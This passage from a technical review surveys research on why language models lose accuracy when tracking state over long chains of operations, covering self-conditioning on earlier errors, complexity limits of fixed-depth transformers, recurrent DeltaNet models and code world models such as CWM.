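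$$\text{accuracy} = \exp(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1})$$

where $\beta_0$ is the error rate for a single step and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the rate grows with each additional step. When $\alpha$ is 1, errors are independent. With $\beta_0 = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1.05$, accuracy would be 98% at 10 steps, 58% at 50 and almost zero at 100. With the same $\beta_0$ and independent errors, it would still be 90% at 100 steps.

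Several other formulas fit the data about equally well, so the good fit is little evidence of the cause, which the researchers leave open. The cause is also harder to find because they put ten problems in each prompt. Adding ten letters to every problem added a hundred letters to the reply, so the errors could depend on the length of one answer, the length of the reply, or both.

Splitting the work also tests whether errors are independent. If each step had the same independent chance $p$ of being correct, splitting a problem of $N$ steps in half would make no difference, because $p^{N/2} \times p^{N/2} = p^N$. But when Hou and colleagues split the Pauli strings into two parts and prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro separately for each, the length at which it got half the problems right rose from about 80 to 136. With three parts, it rose to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less from splitting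 when the overall factor also had to be right. Even when it got every part right, it failed to combine two parts correctly 18% of the time and three parts 24% of the time.

### Easy steps that fail in combination

Sinha and colleagues investigated why error rates grow. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its value, added it to a running total, and replied with only the new total. In Python, this would be `total += d[word]`. The state is a single number, which is simpler to track than a list.

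All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its errors were independent, its error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above its first-turn rate.

The models had difficulty maintaining a state while doing something else. They did lookup or addition alone almost perfectly over many turns. When the researchers supplied the number and the model only had to add it to the total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much more when the model also had to look the number up.

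A wrong total in one turn makes all later totals wrong, but that can't explain the whole decline. The researchers also scored each turn by whether the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. This score also fell over the conversation.

Sinha and colleagues suspected two causes, the growing length of the conversation and the errors it contained. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect, so length alone was not a problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call "self-conditioning". A language model learns to continue text with what is most likely to come next, and after a series of wrong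 totals, another wrong total may become more likely.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier totals, so they may have recalculated the sum from the words. If so, reasoning helped because the models no longer relied on their earlier answers, and the result doesn't show that each step had become more reliable.

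Hiding older turns from an ordinary Gemma 3 model also improved its accuracy, as we would expect if seeing earlier errors makes a model less accurate. Instructing models to check their earlier totals worked less well. The checks used up the available context, and the Qwen3 models often made new errors while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models several words at once. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reach 80% accuracy on sums of more than six words. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 could add more than 100 words, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. All of these are 2025 models.

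### Several updates in one prediction

In *WMIP*, a different group (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on short English prompts about points. Three people start with a few points each, then gain points, lose them or give them to one another, and the model must state one person's final score. Each prompt in the core test has three, five or seven updates. The model can output at most 16 tokens, and an answer counts only if it contains exactly one number and that number is correct.

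The models averaged 84.9% accuracy on arithmetic questions with a single update and 31.7% on the core test. On longer sequences, average accuracy fell to 0.8% at 100 updates. If errors were independent and occurred at the single-update rate, accuracy on the core test would be about 46%, so the models did worse than compounding errors would predict. However, for several reasons, this gap may not be purely a failure of state tracking.

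Some errors come from the token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 because all its answers ran past the 16-token limit. When Hou and colleagues raised the limit to 512 tokens and took the last number in each reply as the answer, it scored 60 out of 60. The table shows how the total score for all 18 models changed on the same 1,080 core questions, with the last number taken as the answer each time.

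| Instructions and limit | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number only, 16 tokens | 355 | 33% |
| Number only, 512 tokens | 550 | 51% |
| Written steps, 512 tokens | 950 | 88% |

The single-step questions are also separate problems, not the first steps of the longer ones. The order of the updates doesn't affect the answer, which is the starting score plus all the changes, so a model could answer correctly without working out an intermediate score. The core test measures how well a model can select several numbers and add them in one prediction. It is weaker evidence about how models handle sequences like pop() and append(5), where the order matters.

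The token limit doesn't explain all the errors. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 never reached the limit on the core test and got 56 of the 60 questions right, but it got only 21 right on the 140 questions with 10 to 100 updates. At 100 updates, 326 of the 360 answers from all the models contained a single number that was wrong.

Selecting the relevant updates seems to be part of the difficulty. When only one update on the core test affected the person in question, the models were right 52.4% of the time, far below their single-step score. In another test, no update affected that person, so the answer was the starting score. Nine models that the researchers ran locally gave 95 answers containing exactly one number on that test, and 86 were wrong. Changes to one person's score may have affected the answer about another. This resembles how removing an object from one box can suppress it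 in other boxes, but nobody has looked for a shared cause inside these models.

The questions closest to data structures asked for the contents of a set, such as a list of permissions, after three to seven changes. With a limit of 48 tokens, the models got about 64% of these right. They got 90% right on questions where each update assigned someone a new colour, location or status. To answer those, a model only needs to find the latest assignment to that person and can ignore the earlier ones.

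### What a fixed number of layers can compute

During a single prediction, information passes through each layer only once. If the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama used one layer for each update, its 32 layers would limit it to 32 dependent updates. It could handle more by combining updates in pairs. For example, it could merge 128 swaps into 64 combined rearrangements, then those into 32, and reach a single rearrangement after seven rounds. But longer chains would still need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed.

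Some chains don't need these rounds. If a program adds numbers to a total, a network can add them all at once. Sinha and colleagues point out that such sums belong to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their components can count. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't solve anything outside this class in one prediction.

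Pushes and pops don't need the rounds either, because the counting method described earlier finds the item that each pop() returns by tracking only the depth of the stack. A queue is even easier, because after three calls to pop(0), the next item to leave is the fourth that entered.

Swaps are different because their order affects the result. Starting from [3, 8, 6], swapping the first two items and then the last two gives [8, 6, 3]. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives [6, 3, 8]. Both sequences contain the same two swaps, so counting operations isn't enough to determine the result.

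| Chain | What the model needs to know | Is counting enough? |
|---|---|---|
| append and pop(0) | how many items have entered and left | yes |
| append and pop() | the depth after each call | yes |
| arbitrary swaps | the combined effect of the swaps, in order | no, if the conjecture below is true |

A swap is a simple permutation, a rearrangement of a fixed set of items. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied the rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. Combining a long series of these is among the hardest problems in the complexity class NC¹. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in another class, TC⁰, in one prediction. Complexity theorists generally believe, but have not proved, that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no such transformer can combine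 these rearrangements correctly at every length in one prediction.

Ordinary Python lists can create the same difficulty. On a list of five items, `xs.insert(0, xs.pop(1))` swaps the first two, and `xs.insert(0, xs.pop(4))` moves the last item to the front. A program can put the five items in any order using only these two lines, repeated as needed. Tracking a chain of insertions and deletions at arbitrary positions can therefore be as hard as tracking arbitrary swaps, although tracking a chain of plain pushes and pops isn't.

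This theory leaves some current errors unexplained, because models also fail on tasks within its limits. GPT-4.1 scored only 0.18 on long stack sequences in the behavioural tests, although counting would have solved them. DeepSeek-V3 failed to add more than six numbers, a task also within the limits. The limits concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may not find that setting. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested a group of 60 operations that belongs to TC⁰, and their transformers without written steps still failed to learn it at long lengths.

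### Python traces and recurrent models

A recurrent network updates a stored state at every token, so the number of successive updates grows with the length of the text and isn't limited by the number of layers. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) compared recurrent networks with transformers on imitation Python sessions. Most lines rearranged the values of five variables, as in `a, b, c, d, e = b, a, c, d, e`, and occasional print statements showed part of the current state.

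Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, was first trained further on sessions of 64 commands. Its accuracy fell as the print statements became less frequent. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model failed with any gap between prints.

The recurrent model in the comparison was DeltaNet. It updates its stored state $H$ at each token $x_i$ by

$$H_i = A(x_i)H_{i-1} + B(x_i), \qquad A(x_i) = I - \beta_i k_i k_i^\top$$

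where $B$ adds new information, $k_i$ is a vector of length 1, and $\beta_i$ controls how strongly the model changes the state along $k_i$. If $\beta_i$ is 1, the model erases whatever lies in that direction. If $\beta_i$ is 2, the update becomes a reflection. With $k_i = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, for example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which exchanges two stored values. A version of DeltaNet that restricts $\beta_i$ to the range from 0 to 1 can erase values in this way but can't swap them.

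Siems and colleagues trained both versions and a transformer from scratch, each with 280 million parameters. The training sessions had up to 64 commands, with print statements up to eight commands apart. In tests with 128 commands and prints 16 commands apart, only the DeltaNet that allowed values up to 2 tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs. The transformer did not learn the task.

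An intervention confirmed that swapping was responsible. One head in layer 12 of the successful model set $\beta_i$ close to 2 for most tokens. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers gradually reduced this head's range until it could no longer perform reflections. Doing the same to the other heads in the layer had no effect.

Real programs can be harder because the text doesn't always determine what a command does. After `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, a model has to track two possible states. A later print statement may rule one out, and the model then has to rescale the probabilities of the rest, which a linear update can't do. Siems and colleagues show mathematically that, in unfavourable sequences, a stored value can halve repeatedly until the computer rounds it to zero. Their experiments use a fixed set of five variables, so they don't show whether DeltaNet could track a list that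 keeps growing.

### Code world models

Developers can keep the architecture the same and train a transformer to write down the state after every command. A "code world model" learns from execution traces, which alternate between the commands a program runs and the values of its variables. If a program starts with [3, 8, 6] and calls append(5) and then pop(0), the trace includes append(5), the list [3, 8, 6, 5], pop(0) and the list [8, 6, 5]. Variables that haven't changed appear only as two dots.

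*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines the errors of one such model, CWM. CWM correctly predicted the output of short Python programs 85.0% of the time on the CruxEval-O benchmark and 91.4% on problems from HumanEval. Most of these programs are ordinary code, including operations on lists, so the results are closer to the subject of this report than tests with boxes or running totals.

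Some failures occurred because the trace exceeded its 8,000-token limit. This happened to CWM in 4.1% of the HumanEval cases, nearly half of all its failures there. The causes included long loops, processing text one character at a time, and loops that change a list while stepping through it. Growing lists use up tokens especially quickly. If a program appends 100 items one at a time and the trace prints the whole list after each call, it has to print 5,050 items, which would exceed the limit once commas are included. CWM would then run out of tokens before reaching the answer, even if it got every append right.

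Text strings caused most of the other errors. They accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on CruxEval-O, excluding traces that ran out of space, but only 46% of the expected outputs. Lists accounted for 9% of the wrong answers.

To compare data types in programs with the same structure, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. CWM was correct on all ten problems with five nested list functions and all ten with five nested set functions. These samples are small, and a model with 75% true accuracy would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. The string results are much clearer. Rahmani kept only functions that CWM applied correctly at least 90% of the time on their own, and their average accuracy was 95.3%. If errors were independent, accuracy on five nested string functions would be 79%, but it was 25%.

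Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. CWM's tokenizer represents "-." as a single token, but it groups the same characters differently inside "a-.-.b", so that token never appears there. When CWM has to split "a-.-.b" at every "-.", it can't find the separator by matching tokens. Each operation can also change how the tokenizer divides the rest of the string, which could explain why errors grow so quickly. This explanation fits the examples, but Rahmani did not test it on a model that reads individual characters.

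Rewriting the nested string functions to show more intermediate values in the trace improved accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points, so hidden intermediate values were not the main cause of the errors.

For long chains, Rahmani used programs of 8 to 128 commands that rearranged five variables, with the full state after each command. CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands, usually because it wrote the wrong next command and then correctly applied it. When Rahmani supplied each command and CWM only had to predict the states, it got the final state right 90% of the time at 128 commands, the longest length tested. If any error in a state persists to the end, that corresponds to an error rate of less than 0.1% per step.

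So the weak point was copying the program, an operation that leaves the state unchanged. Five variables have only 120 possible orders, so at least eight commands in a program of 128 must repeat an earlier one. A model that finds its place by matching the last command could then continue from the wrong line. Matching several commands would help, but this may be harder for an induction head because the trace puts a state between consecutive commands and the program doesn't. Rahmani did not examine CWM's internal vectors, so the mechanism is unknown.

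### Why written states help

Once a model has written [8, 6, 5], that list becomes part of its input. The next call is a single operation on a list given in full, and the model can use all its layers for it. The number of layers needed no longer grows with the length of the chain.

Zhang and colleagues studied how this works in small transformers with GPT-2's design. Each problem listed a series of operations, and the model wrote the state after every one. The models learned to track even rearrangements of five items, which ordinary transformers could not track over long sequences. Activation patching showed that the feed-forward layers did most of the computation at each step. Attention brought the next operation to the position of the last written state, where the late feed-forward layers combined the two into a new state.

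The researchers then inserted errors among the written states. An error in an earlier state had almost no effect on the next prediction, but an error in the last state reduced accuracy to 1.7%. A model following the rule should behave this way. In these tasks, applying the same operation to two different states always produces different results, so correctly updating a wrong state always gives a wrong result. Training on sequences with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%, probably because the model learned to recover the true state from earlier information.

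In self-conditioning, by contrast, errors from much earlier turns also make new errors more likely. The small model learned in training that only the last state matters, but a general-purpose model has to infer this from the conversation and may treat earlier errors as examples to follow.

Writing out the states doesn't remove every limit on length, however. When Zhang and colleagues trained their model on sequences of up to 20 operations, it was 99% accurate at 20 operations, 24% at 24 and 0% at 30. The single steps at length 30 were no different from those it had already learned, but it had to search through more operations and states to find the right pair.

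Larger models show similar problems with the arithmetic procedures. Among the ten models that usually wrote out their steps, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% in the shortest procedures to 28% in the longest. Simple arithmetic mistakes were the most common first error. But errors in following the procedure, such as using the wrong earlier result or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors. Models also failed more often to give a usable answer, and these failures made up 43.1% of wrong answers at 95 steps. Panda and colleagues do not claim that these results apply to code.

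Accuracy also depends on what the model writes at each step. In the arithmetic procedures, each step adds only one new number, so later steps may need results from several lines back. Accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower when steps could use results from up to seven steps back than when they used only the most recent one. Reprinting the whole list at each step puts everything the next operation needs in one place, but it uses up the available tokens much faster.

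### Which errors come from single steps

For a weak model, failures on single operations may be enough to explain failures on chains. CodeLlama-13B listed a box's contents correctly only 32% of the time after one removal. At the same error rate, it would get three such lists in a row right about 3% of the time. An incomplete circuit for listing items would therefore cause more errors in a written trace, which lists the contents after each step, than in a direct answer, which lists them only once.

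A single-step mechanism can also cause errors that no single-step test reveals. If a model suppresses a removed item everywhere, this may do no harm until a later call puts the item back. Trouble counting from the end of a list may not show until the second or third pop(). Writing out the list solves the counting problem but may not solve the suppression problem, since the old instruction to remove the item remains in the text.

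Other errors occur only over multiple steps. Identifying the circuit that finds the item for one pop() doesn't explain why earlier wrong answers make the next answer worse, or why a trace runs out of tokens. When a model chooses the wrong next command, it has failed to find the right place in the program, so research on copying is more relevant than research on insertion or removal. And when models perform lookup and addition almost perfectly but fail to combine them, studying either operation alone won't reveal the cause.

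To measure the two sources of error separately, researchers could run each operation in a chain as its own problem, starting from the correct intermediate list, and multiply the success rates. For 20 operations with 99% accuracy each, this gives 82%. If the model completes only 40% of the actual chains, single-step errors can't account for the drop from 82% to 40%. Replacing the model's intermediate lists with correct ones, and then its commands with correct ones, would show whether wrong lists or wrong commands cause the remaining failures.
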